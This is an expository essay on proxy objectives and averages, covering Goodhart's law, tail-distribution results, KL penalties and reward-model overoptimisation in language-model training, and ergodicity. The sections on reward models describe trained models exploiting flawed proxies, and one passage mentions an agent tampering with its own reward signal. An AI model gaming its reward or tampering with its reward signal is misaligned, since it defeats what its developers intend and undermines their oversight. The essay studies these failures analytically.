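# Fitness, free energy and reward as proxy objectives: why optimising an average need not constrain the individual

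## Proxies, averages and three senses of optimising

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people or processes optimise in place of a goal that is harder to measure. Test marks stand in for learning, and the numerical reward that engineers give an AI system during training stands in for the behaviour they want. Many theorists in biology and neuroscience similarly treat living systems as maximising fitness or minimising free energy, although nobody chose these quantities as targets.

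Most of these numbers are also averages over many pupils, many organisms, or many ways a process could have unfolded. An average can reach its best possible value while the individual items it covers differ widely. This problem is separate from that of a badly chosen proxy, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a school sets a single mathematics test at the end of each year. The headteacher's goal, written V, is for pupils to be able to use mathematics. She cannot observe this ability directly, so she uses test marks as a proxy, written U. The school's mean mark is an aggregate, which is one number computed over many members, in this case the pupils.

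The same figure is often both a proxy and an average. The mean mark, for example, is a proxy for learning, averaged over pupils. But one pupil's mark is a proxy that isn't averaged over pupils, and if the headteacher could observe understanding directly, its mean across pupils would be an average but not a proxy.

### Goodhart's law

The warning that proxies fail under pressure is usually named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former chief adviser to the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had been most steadily related to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. In his encyclopedia entry on the subject, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the other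 upheavals of 1973–74 would have disturbed some of them anyway. But he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

He made the point at a conference in Sydney that year, and a bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) traces the first reference to the law to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management". He claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". By his own account, this was a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. One weakness of the observation is that a bank that picks the steadiest of several relations has probably picked one that was steady partly by luck, so part of the later decline may have happened without any pressure.

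In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) stresses that the regularities Goodhart described are real, not spurious correlations, but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. If the institutions change, the regularities may disappear. For the monetary case, McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. Money can then move out of whatever category the target covers.

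The version most people know came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in a paper on the auditing of British universities that began as a Cambridge lecture, reworded his version as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Her sentence is now often attributed to Goodhart, as in *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a paper on training language models.

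Goodhart's wording concerns the relation between two observed variables, money and incomes, when a controller uses one to move the other. He claimed only that the regularity "tends" to collapse. Strathern's wording omits both the second variable and "tends", which makes it easier to apply to hospitals or exams but too strong if taken literally. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) group cases from neuroscience, economics and ecology under the label "proxy failure" and note that the failure is often only partial.

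*Goodhart's law* gives two reasons why the relation breaks down. First, people who face a target change their behaviour to meet it. This is the core of the Lucas critique, a more fully developed argument in economics from the same period. Second, the authorities want to report success, and may adjust their own conduct or overlook manipulation. Campbell's law, which is older still by some accounts, is that the more weight social indicators carry in decisions, the more people corrupt them and the more the indicators distort the process they were supposed to monitor.

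*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between the optimiser's goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. "Collapse" is a little strong, since some cases are partial. It is enough for optimisation to weaken or reverse the relationship.

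### What "optimise" can mean

The word "optimise" covers several different situations. In one, the headteacher deliberately pursues the mean mark. She predicts how each option would affect it and chooses the one she expects to raise it most. If the exam board announces that next year's test will be all geometry, she rewrites the timetable that week.

A selection process can raise the same number without anyone in a school pursuing it. Imagine a district with three equal-sized schools whose mean marks are 50, 60 and 70, where all the teachers teach as they always have. Each summer the council closes the lowest-scoring school and opens a copy of the highest-scoring one in its place. After one round the schools' means are 60, 70 and 70, and the district mean has risen from 60 to about 67. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection in a similar way, with a regulator who sets a threshold and permits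 only those states of the system whose proxy value clears it. They count evolution as a further case, in which the states selected in one generation produce the likely states of the next, though in nature no one does the selecting.

If the test switched to geometry, this district would also respond, but only by closing more schools, and only if some school already happened to teach geometry well. So predictions depend on whether an agent or a selection process is raising a number, even when both have raised it by the same amount.

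The weakest sense is as-if optimisation. A chain hanging between two posts takes the shape with the lowest potential energy, and a physicist can calculate the curve by solving a minimisation problem. This description is accurate and useful, even though the chain represents nothing and selection did not produce its shape. An as-if description often fits successful agents and products of selection too, so an observer cannot use it to tell which of the three kinds of system they are looking at. If a system behaves as if it minimised some quantity, that alone is not evidence that anything in the system represents the quantity or would act to protect it.

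### What the average runs over

"On average" is incomplete until someone says over what. Four cases come up repeatedly.

| The average runs over | One member is | In the school | In the theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A population | One individual | The mean mark of this year's pupils | Mean fitness of a population |
| An ensemble of trajectories | One possible course of events | A pupil's mean mark over all the ways the year could go from a given September | The average flow in the free energy principle |
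| Time | One moment or period in a single history | One pupil's mean mark over ten years of tests | Long-run growth of one lineage |
| A training distribution | One example or episode, weighted by how often it occurs | The mean mark over practice papers, where common question types count for more | Expected return of a trained agent |

These can differ even for the same pupil. Most trajectories in an ensemble never happen, since the pupil lives through only one of the years that might have followed from the same September. Rare cases barely affect an average over a training distribution, so the average can hide poor results on them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) similarly treats a static benchmark as a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so that a high score shows low average error on that distribution but cannot show that the system will do well once the distribution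 shifts.

### Two ways to be disappointed

A numerical example shows how the two failures differ. The first case isolates the proxy failure by assuming that all pupils are alike, so averaging plays no part. The syllabus has 50 topics, and the test always covers the same 10. Before anyone focuses much on marks, each pupil learns 30 topics, including 6 of the 10 on the test and 24 of the other 40. Each pupil therefore scores 60 per cent on the test and knows 60 per cent of the syllabus.

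Then the headteacher makes the mark a target. Teachers drill the 10 tested topics until every pupil knows them all, and have time for only 15 of the others. The mark, U, rises from 60 to 100 per cent, but each pupil now knows only 25 of the 50 topics, so V falls from 60 to 50 per cent. This is a Goodhart effect. John and colleagues also open with the example of teaching to the test, and argue that wherever incentives or selection act on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that makes the proxy a worse approximation of the goal.

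Now suppose the test is perfect, so that marks measure exactly what the headteacher cares about. Four pupils each have a mark of 50, and the school has 16 hours of extra tuition to divide among them. Each hour raises one pupil's mark by 5, up to a ceiling of 100. The 16 hours can add at most 80 marks in total, so the highest possible mean is 70.

- Four hours for each pupil gives marks of 70, 70, 70 and 70.
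- Ten hours for one pupil and six for another gives 100, 80, 50 and 50.

The mean is 70 in both cases, which is its maximum. Someone who knows only that the school has maximised its mean mark cannot tell whether a particular pupil got ten hours of help or none. This is underdetermination, and it arises even though nothing has gone wrong with the measure and the optimisation has fully succeeded.

The remedies have little in common. A test that samples the whole syllabus would remove the reason to drill 10 topics, but it would not settle who gets the tuition. Maximising an average constrains individuals only when some further condition applies. The headteacher could require a minimum mark for every pupil, for example. Or, if each extra hour of tuition helped a pupil less than the one before, an even split would give the highest average, so maximising the average would determine how much tuition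 each of these four pupils gets.

Uneven tuition is a different failure from a Goodhart effect, though the two often occur together in practice. A Goodhart effect requires a relationship that held until optimisation broke it. The mean never determined the individual marks, whether or not anyone was trying to raise it. A critic might reply that the distinction is only verbal, because if the headteacher really wants every pupil to do well, the mean mark is itself a proxy for that aim and the uneven tuition is one more case of Goodhart's law. This is partly right, but someone who watched for a correlation to break, which is the natural way to look for a Goodhart effect, would miss the tuition problem.

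### Fitness, free energy and reward

Fitness in evolutionary biology is expected reproductive success, roughly the average number of offspring left by an organism of a given kind in a given environment. Biologists assign fitness to individuals, traits or genotypes, and a claim true of one may be false of another. Even an individual's fitness is an expected value, so the mean fitness of a population is an average of expected values.

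Free energy here means variational free energy, a quantity from statistics named after free energy in physics. It is an upper bound on surprisal, which is high when a system is in a state that is improbable for it. Theorists use this bound because a system could not compute its own surprisal without complete knowledge of its environment. Free energy equals surprisal plus the error of an approximate belief about the hidden causes of what the system senses.

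Reward is a number that a learning agent receives as it acts. Training adjusts the agent to raise its expected return, which is the mean total reward over the episodes it may meet. Designers write the reward by hand or train a second model to supply it, and *Elephant in the Room* describes such a reward model as an imperfect proxy of human intentions. An agent trained this way may or may not pursue reward, and it may not pursue anything.

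Free energy is the hardest of the three to place among the senses of optimising. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, an observer can interpret any self-organising system with a suitable statistical boundary between inside and outside as drawing inferences about its surroundings. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, find that proponents interpret the principle in two ways and do not always make clear which they intend. On the literal reading, the system's most probable states change in the direction that lowers free energy. On the weaker reading, only an average over many trajectories points in that direction, and the system behaves "as if" it were minimising free energy on average.

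The weaker reading leads Aguilera and colleagues to compare free energy minimisation with evolution. We can infer little about any one organism from the statement that a population's actions maximise fitness on average, because what each organism does depends on its own history. The question is whether we can infer equally little about an organism from the statement that a system minimises free energy on average.

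## How a proxy comes apart from its goal

The comparison between free energy and fitness is about averages, and it would hold even if both quantities were exactly what a theorist wanted to measure. Proxies can fail for other reasons, which Manheim and Garrabrant sort into four variants. In the regressional variant, anyone who picks the highest scores also picks errors that happened to raise them. In the extremal variant, very high scores come from conditions unlike those in which the proxy worked. In the causal variant, someone intervenes on the system and breaks the link between proxy and goal. In the adversarial variant, other agents respond to the proxy in pursuit of their own goals.

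### Regressional: selecting for luck

Suppose a pupil's mark U is the sum of her ability V and an independent error X, such as luck with the questions. V and X are normally distributed with mean zero and variances 1 and s² respectively. A headteacher wants to know the expected ability of a pupil with mark u.

For two jointly normal variables with mean zero, the best estimate of one from the other is a straight line through the origin. Its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the variable she can see. The covariance of U and V is 1, because U contains V once and the error is independent of V. The variance of U is 1 + s². So

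E[V | U = u] = u / (1 + s²).

If s = 1, ability and luck have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of their sum. The expected ability is therefore half the mark.

The headteacher now picks the pupil with the highest mark out of 1,000. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. Marks have a standard deviation of √2, so the top mark averages about 4.6, and the ability of the pupil who earned it averages about 2.3. If she could rank pupils by ability directly, the ability of her pick would average about 3.24. With a million pupils, the top mark averages about 6.9 and the ability of the pupil who earned it about 3.4. She overestimates that pupil's ability if she reads the mark as ability, but picking from a larger group still gets her a more able pupil on average. Halving every mark would correct the overestimate without changing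 whom she picks.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant because it affects every inexact measure. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that it is not Goodhart's law. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person available will probably not be the best player, and the imperfect correlation between height and ability is enough to explain why. The mark was an imperfect guide to ability before the headteacher used it, and it is no worse a guide at the top, since the slope is 1/(1 + s²) everywhere. The post would reserve the term "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation.

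This seems mostly right, although by the post's own account the correlation usually shrinks within a selected group. In the example with s = 1, it is about 0.71 across all pupils but about 0.25 among the top one in a thousand, because their marks barely differ while their luck still varies. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern "benign" because the goal keeps rising even as the correlation falls to zero.

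If ability and error have covariance c, the slope becomes (1 + c)/(1 + s² + 2c), which reduces to the earlier formula when c is zero. The slope still has the same sign at every mark. So in the normal model, a proxy that is positively related to its goal at first stays positively related to it, however strong the selection. The relationship can reverse only with a different kind of error.

### Extremal: what lies in the tail

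Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Among ordinary adults, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and that relationship did not hold for him.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes to such failures. Someone may have fitted too simple a model to ordinary data, so that terms too small to notice there become large at the extremes. Or the relationship itself may change past some point a:

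V = U + x when U ≤ a, and V = U + y when U > a.

For example, if a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit, the relationship between its readings and wind damage changes at that limit.

How strictly one can select on a proxy before the results get worse depends on how common large errors are compared with large values of the goal. Suppose an exam board marks a million scripts. True ability is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and marks equal ability exactly, except that a computer fault adds a random amount between 10 and 1,000 to one script in every thousand. A university that takes the top 10 per cent gets an average ability of about 9.5. If it takes the top 0.2 per cent, half of its intake got in because of the fault, and the average falls to 7.5. The top 0.1 per cent consists entirely of faulty scripts, and average ability is 5, the same as if the university had chosen students at random.

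A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws, in which the chance falls as a power of x such as x⁻³, are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out the effect of selection for several pairs of goal and error distributions, with the error independent of the goal.

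| Goal V | Error X | What happens to the goal as selection on U tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | It rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | It rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | It keeps rising, and the proxy's correlation with it approaches 1 |

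The two middle rows differ because of how a pupil's chance of clearing the bar depends on her ability. With an exponential error, once the bar is above 1, raising it further cuts every pupil's chance by the same factor, so the mix of successful pupils stops changing. If the mean error is 0.1, their mean ability stays at about 0.9 however high the bar goes.

If errors follow a power law, ability matters less as the bar rises. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls as x⁻³. At a bar of 10, a pupil of ability 1 is about 37 per cent more likely to clear it than a pupil of ability 0. At a bar of 100, she is only 3 per cent more likely to clear it, so selection near the top is almost random.

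A high correlation in ordinary data does little to ensure that a proxy will remain a good guide to its goal under strong selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that, for a proxy with a correlation of 0.98 and normal errors, the correlation becomes weak only when selection is stricter than about one candidate in 185,000. With the same correlation but a bounded goal and power-law errors, problems can start at around the top fifth. Other distributions give different thresholds. In one of their cases where both the goal and the error follow power laws, problems begin only at about one in four million.

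These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. If errors are largest where the goal is low, selecting for a high proxy can lower the goal rather than just fail to raise it. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal averages 1 before selection and large errors occur mostly when it is near zero. Unlike in the independent case, a lighter-tailed error distribution gives a worse result here, because a large error then requires an even smaller goal value. At a proxy threshold of 10, the goal averages roughly 0.01 with one error distribution and 0.0001 with a lighter-tailed one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a case in which the goal falls without limit.

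They also simulated a recommender system whose designer underestimates how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the measure gave a real satisfaction of 986, while the best setting gave 56,539. They offer this toy model only as a suggestion of what could go wrong.

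### Why a penalty for drifting may not help

Engineers who train language models on human feedback face this problem directly. They fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. To keep the language model in the region where the reward model is accurate, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

E[U] − β · KL(π, π₀).

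Here π is the trained model's distribution over outputs, π₀ is the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's outputs. It is large when the trained model often produces outputs that the original almost never would.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed. If all outputs that score above some huge value t have their combined probability raised to c/t, the average score rises by roughly c or more, because each of those outputs scores above t. The divergence rises by about c/t times a logarithm that grows more slowly than t, so for large t the penalty barely increases.

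For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Outputs that score above a million then average 1.5 million. Raising their probability to one in 100,000 adds about 15 to the average score, with a divergence from the original model of only about 0.0003. The trained model behaves as before in 99,999 cases out of 100,000, so its performance on the goal hardly changes. If scores were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, adding 15 to the average would require a divergence of more than 110.

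If the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, weakening the penalty lets the expected goal rise without limit, provided the goal is also light-tailed and has no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues therefore used two open reward models to score 30,000 random strings each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 outputs of a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A chat model that produced their best find 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of over 13 but gain only two or three hundredths of a point in average reward.

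This is puzzling because earlier experiments had shown reward models failing under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. They give an example of an error that is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of the goal, but occurs only when the goal is between −1 and 1. Extreme proxy values then come almost entirely from these mediocre cases. Alternatively, the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails than the two Kwa and colleagues tested, or a better search might have found extreme scores.

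### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A proxy's errors can be systematic. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit some of what the designer cares about. It describes a state of the world by a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible value. True utility increases with every attribute, while the proxy increases with some and ignores the rest. A cost function, which also increases with every attribute, limits which states are feasible.

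They prove that if optimisation of the proxy settles on some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and score higher.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can go below zero, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone. At the starting point, x = y = 3 and utility is 6. The optimiser can first raise x using the unused budget, which takes utility to about 6.6. After that, x can rise only if y falls, and utility drops to about 4.25 when y reaches zero. A compromise that used the whole budget with x = y would also have given about 6.6, and kept both attributes.

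Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition, called compactness, under which optimising the proxy must do harm. Roughly, it requires that among feasible states above any given level of utility, no attribute can increase or decrease without limit. They show that this condition holds if and only if optimising any such proxy would push true utility below any chosen level, provided an omitted attribute could fall far enough.

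Neth argues that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the attributes the proxy omits may not be able to fall that far. If the example starts at x = y = 2, the same optimisation raises utility from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lower bound, and proxies can surely fail for those too.

He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that every best feasible state keeps some omitted attribute above its minimum, in which case maximising the proxy must miss the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy must then lead to a worse state than the present one. The start at x = y = 3 meets this second condition, but the start at x = y = 2 does not.

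Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem already implies that the omitted attributes fall to their minimum. The argument therefore depends mostly on that theorem's assumptions. Attributes must compete for the same resources, and it must always be possible to raise the proxy further by sacrificing something else. The school that drilled the 10 tested topics violates the second assumption, because once every pupil scores 100 per cent, dropping the 15 untested topics they still know cannot raise marks further. Neth also points out that the results concern only the long run, so they don't show how soon the harm arrives.

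### Finding the peak by experiment

Experimenters can look for the point at which optimising a proxy further starts to harm the goal, provided they can measure the goal. To make this measurement possible, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

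They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score as

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

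where α and β are constants that depend on the method, the size of the proxy model and the amount of data behind it. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance.

Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised about as much, and their gold scores peaked at a similar distance. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score, so in these experiments it worked no better than stopping early.

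A later method, direct preference optimisation, trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, but it has the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also lists direct preference optimisation among the methods that degrade as the model drifts further.

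Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence.

Each half of the formula comes from a limit on how much gold reward a model can gain. If the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a model allowed to diverge by K can gain at most σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data. Answers that appear in no comparison all look average, so a model can do no better than pick the best answer that does appear, and the largest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N). The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of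 the amount of data, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 more units of divergence.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The difference between √log M and log M is too small to show which fits better. When the labels contained no noise, the results for the two larger proxies supported √log M more clearly.

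Either way, extra data raises the peak, but very slowly. Aouad and colleagues used a model rather than a person as the judge, and they did not train a language model against the proxies.

Their theory also predicts only that the goal levels off, and does not explain why it declines past the peak. In the idealised version, the proxy is the exact expected value of the goal given the data, like the headteacher's halved marks, and selecting more strictly by such a proxy never lowers the goal on average. A decline therefore suggests that real reward models are miscalibrated on the outputs that optimisation selects, which fits Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that the proxy's error is related to the goal.

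### Causal: acting on the proxy

The cases so far have mostly involved choosing among outputs or candidates by their scores, which differs from changing the scores themselves. A headteacher who admits pupils with high marks gets able pupils, on average, but altering the marks in the register doesn't change the pupils' ability. If U is a pupil's mark and V is their ability, E[V | U = u] rises with u, but if she sets U to u by hand, the expected ability remains E[V].

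Manheim and Garrabrant draw three versions of this as causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects.

- Shared cause, U ← C → V. Two tests both depend on a pupil's general skill at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill in everyone, marks on both tests may rise, but one test now predicts the other less well, because the remaining differences come from elsewhere.
- Intermediary, V → C → U. Understanding leads to good written answers, which lead to good marks. A teacher who hands out model answers to memorise fixes C directly, and marks stop depending on understanding.
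- Manipulation of the metric. The teacher changes the mark itself and leaves everything else alone.

The shared-cause version need not be bad, because the pupils have improved at both tests and both may measure something worth having. But the teacher has lost information, so a second round of effort guided by the same test will achieve less than the first.

A causal effect can make a proxy fail even when nobody has misunderstood anything. A planner may have an accurate model of wind speeds across a region and put windmills wherever the wind is strongest. If she builds enough of them, the windmills slow the wind, and the relationship she relied on no longer holds.

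### Adversarial: agents who respond

In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying residents a bounty for each rat's tail they handed in. Residents handed in large numbers of tails, but officials then began to notice live rats without tails, which people had released so the rats could keep breeding. Officials also discovered that some residents were raising rats for the bounty.

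Before the bounty, a severed tail was good evidence of a dead rat, because hardly anyone had a reason to cut the tail off a live one. Payment created that reason. It also made living rats valuable, which gave residents an interest in the opposite of what the administration wanted. Manheim and Garrabrant use a similar story about cobras in colonial India, which they treat as possibly legendary, and call the pattern a cobra effect. The regulator adds the proxy to the agent's own goal:

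new goal of the agent = old goal of the agent + U.

The agent then looks for the easiest way to raise U, including through causes the regulator never considered because nobody had used them before.

Agents can also exploit a proxy without being rewarded for raising it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator measures the goal plus an error, V + X, and the agent favours options for which W · X is high, where W is the agent's own goal. Suppose a firm sells revision courses and wants high fees, W. Some courses teach test-taking tricks, X, that raise marks without improving understanding, V. Fees and tricks may be unrelated across all possible courses, but the firm offers only courses with high fees and plenty of tricks. A headteacher who picks from the firm's list by marks gained will tend to pick courses heavy in tricks, and so pay high fees.

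*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" covers too much, since a company that reports false earnings and an agent that tampers with its own reward signal may deserve separate categories. It adds that the other variants have statistical or causal definitions while the adversarial one depends on what the agents want, so nobody can show that the four don't overlap or that they cover every case. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had described the adversarial variant as the least settled. He later concluded that every multi-agent failure is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

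The Hanoi case supports him. Residents who cut the tails off live rats were manipulating the metric, which is the third causal version. On this view, the adversarial variant explains why the other failures occur, and it matters because an agent who profits from a flaw will search for it.

### Is the pressure general?

John and colleagues treat the Hanoi rat bounty as one instance of a general pressure on imperfect proxies. The pressure arises when agents differ in how they achieve the proxy and successful ways of achieving it spread, even if the agents understand and intend nothing. If some of these ways do not serve the goal, they spread too, and the proxy becomes a worse guide to the goal. The authors mean the argument to cover both a peahen choosing a mate and a ministry ranking hospitals.

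The tail theorems show that selection on an imperfect proxy is not enough to make it diverge from its goal. With normal errors, the goal keeps rising under selection, and when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, selection makes the proxy a better guide. These results don't contradict John and colleagues, because the theorems hold the candidates and their errors fixed, while John and colleagues have in mind populations that change in response to the proxy, as Hanoi's residents did. For the proxy to diverge, the candidates must also be able to produce errors that were rare or absent before.

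Researchers can test the claim that proxies under pressure tend to fail by comparing them with similar proxies that nobody targets. The comparison is needed because, whenever a proxy holds up, a defender of the claim can say that some other force offset the pressure. Goodhart's remark about the targeted measures of money was an informal comparison of this kind. A 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues summarise, offers more limited support. It shows that, apart from trivial cases, a reward that no policy could exploit must rank all policies exactly as the true goal does. This means that almost any imperfect proxy can fail, but it doesn't show that such proxies tend to.

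In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that a gap between what developers intend and what a general-purpose AI system does is unavoidable. They think severe failure is plausibly the default outcome under strong optimisation, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point it would begin. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

Their claim about the default is weaker than their claim about the breaking point. Not knowing how errors are distributed is no evidence that they are heavy-tailed, or that they are largest where the goal's value is low, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested showed little sign of heavy tails. But the breaking point is hard to locate, because it depends on rare errors that ordinary data hardly contain. Even Gao and colleagues could find it only because they had a gold score to check against.

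## What an average says about its members

The gold score that Gao and colleagues tracked was itself an average over many prompts. So even people who can measure a goal directly often see only its average, and have to work out what the average implies for any one case.

Suppose 1,000 pupils sit an exam. A pupil's loss is the share of the marks they fail to get, from 0 for a perfect paper to 1 for a blank one. The mean loss is 0.01 in each of these cases:

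- Every pupil loses 1 per cent of the marks.
- A hundred pupils lose 10 per cent each, and the other 900 lose nothing.
- Ten pupils hand in blank papers, and the other 990 get everything right.

The mean does rule some things out. Eleven blank papers would add up to a loss of 11, but a mean of 0.01 over 1,000 pupils allows a total of only 10. Markov's inequality generalises this. If a loss L is never negative and has mean m, then for any positive level a,

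P(L ≥ a) ≤ m/a.

Members with a loss of at least a contribute at least a · P(L ≥ a) to the mean, m, and nobody contributes less than zero, so m must be at least that large. With a mean loss of 0.01, at most 1 per cent of papers can be blank, at most 2 per cent of pupils can lose half their marks or more, and at most 10 per cent can lose a tenth or more. The mean alone can't give tighter limits, because ten blank papers would reach the first exactly, twenty pupils losing half their marks would reach the second, and a hundred losing a tenth would reach the third, provided everyone else loses nothing.

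The inequality fails if good results can cancel bad ones. When gains have no upper limit, a high mean is compatible with any number of disasters. If the score does have an upper limit, subtracting the score from that limit gives a non-negative loss, and the inequality applies to that loss.

If the mean loss is exactly zero, the limit is zero for every positive a, so the share of members with any loss is zero. In the exam, every paper is then perfect. If the average runs over a continuous range of cases, exceptions may exist, but their total probability is zero.

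A mean loss close to zero implies much less about individual members than a mean of exactly zero, especially about rare cases. If the mean loss is m, a member that makes up a share w of the average can have a loss as high as m/w. If one type of question makes up a millionth of a training distribution, the mean loss must fall below one in a million to rule out total failure (a loss of 1) on that type. Questions that never occur in the distribution have no weight, so even a mean of zero implies nothing about them.

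### The mean player and the typical player

Markov's inequality also applies to wealth that cannot fall below zero, but there it only limits how many people can have much more than the mean. It sets no lower limit on the typical person's wealth. Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory uses a repeated coin toss to show how far typical wealth can be from the mean. Heads multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6.

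The average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing gets heads about half the time, and one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

After 100 rounds, the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake. The median player has had 50 heads and 50 tails, and is left with 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent of the stake. Only about 14 per cent of players are ahead. The roughly 1 per cent who have reached the mean hold about 98 per cent of the money. Players with around 72 heads contribute most to the mean, but only about one player in 160,000 does that well. The average among 1,000 players would therefore usually be far below 131 times the stake.

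The first calculation is an ensemble average, and the second, which follows one player, is a time average. Peters calls a quantity ergodic if these two averages agree. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann show that the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, although wealth in this game is not. Over many rounds, the average change converges with probability one to its expected value, (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2, or about −0.05 a round.

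The outcome depends on how the gamble repeats. Suppose each head instead added 50p and each tail took away 40p, whatever the player already had. The mean gain would be 5p a round, and a player's own average would approach 5p as well. About 86 per cent of players would be ahead after 100 rounds.

The average flow of a stochastic system likewise differs from its single trajectories. This difference underlies bet-hedging in biology, in which organisms trade a lower average number of offspring for less variation in that number.

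### Peters and the expected-utility theorists

Peters concludes that the expected value is a poor guide for an individual, who lives through only one possible history and cannot collect winnings from the others. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) accept its use when people pool and share their results, or when the quantity is ergodic and someone observes it for long enough.

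Players of this gamble do better in the long run if they pool their money. If two players with equal wealth toss separate coins and split their combined money evenly after every round, each loses only about 0.2 per cent a round in the long run. With three players, each gains about 1.6 per cent a round, and the gain approaches 5 per cent as the group grows. Peters also simulated agents facing a 5 per cent chance of losing 95 per cent of their wealth. Five agents who insured one another whenever a contract raised their own long-run growth did far better than five who judged each contract by expected wealth and never bought insurance.

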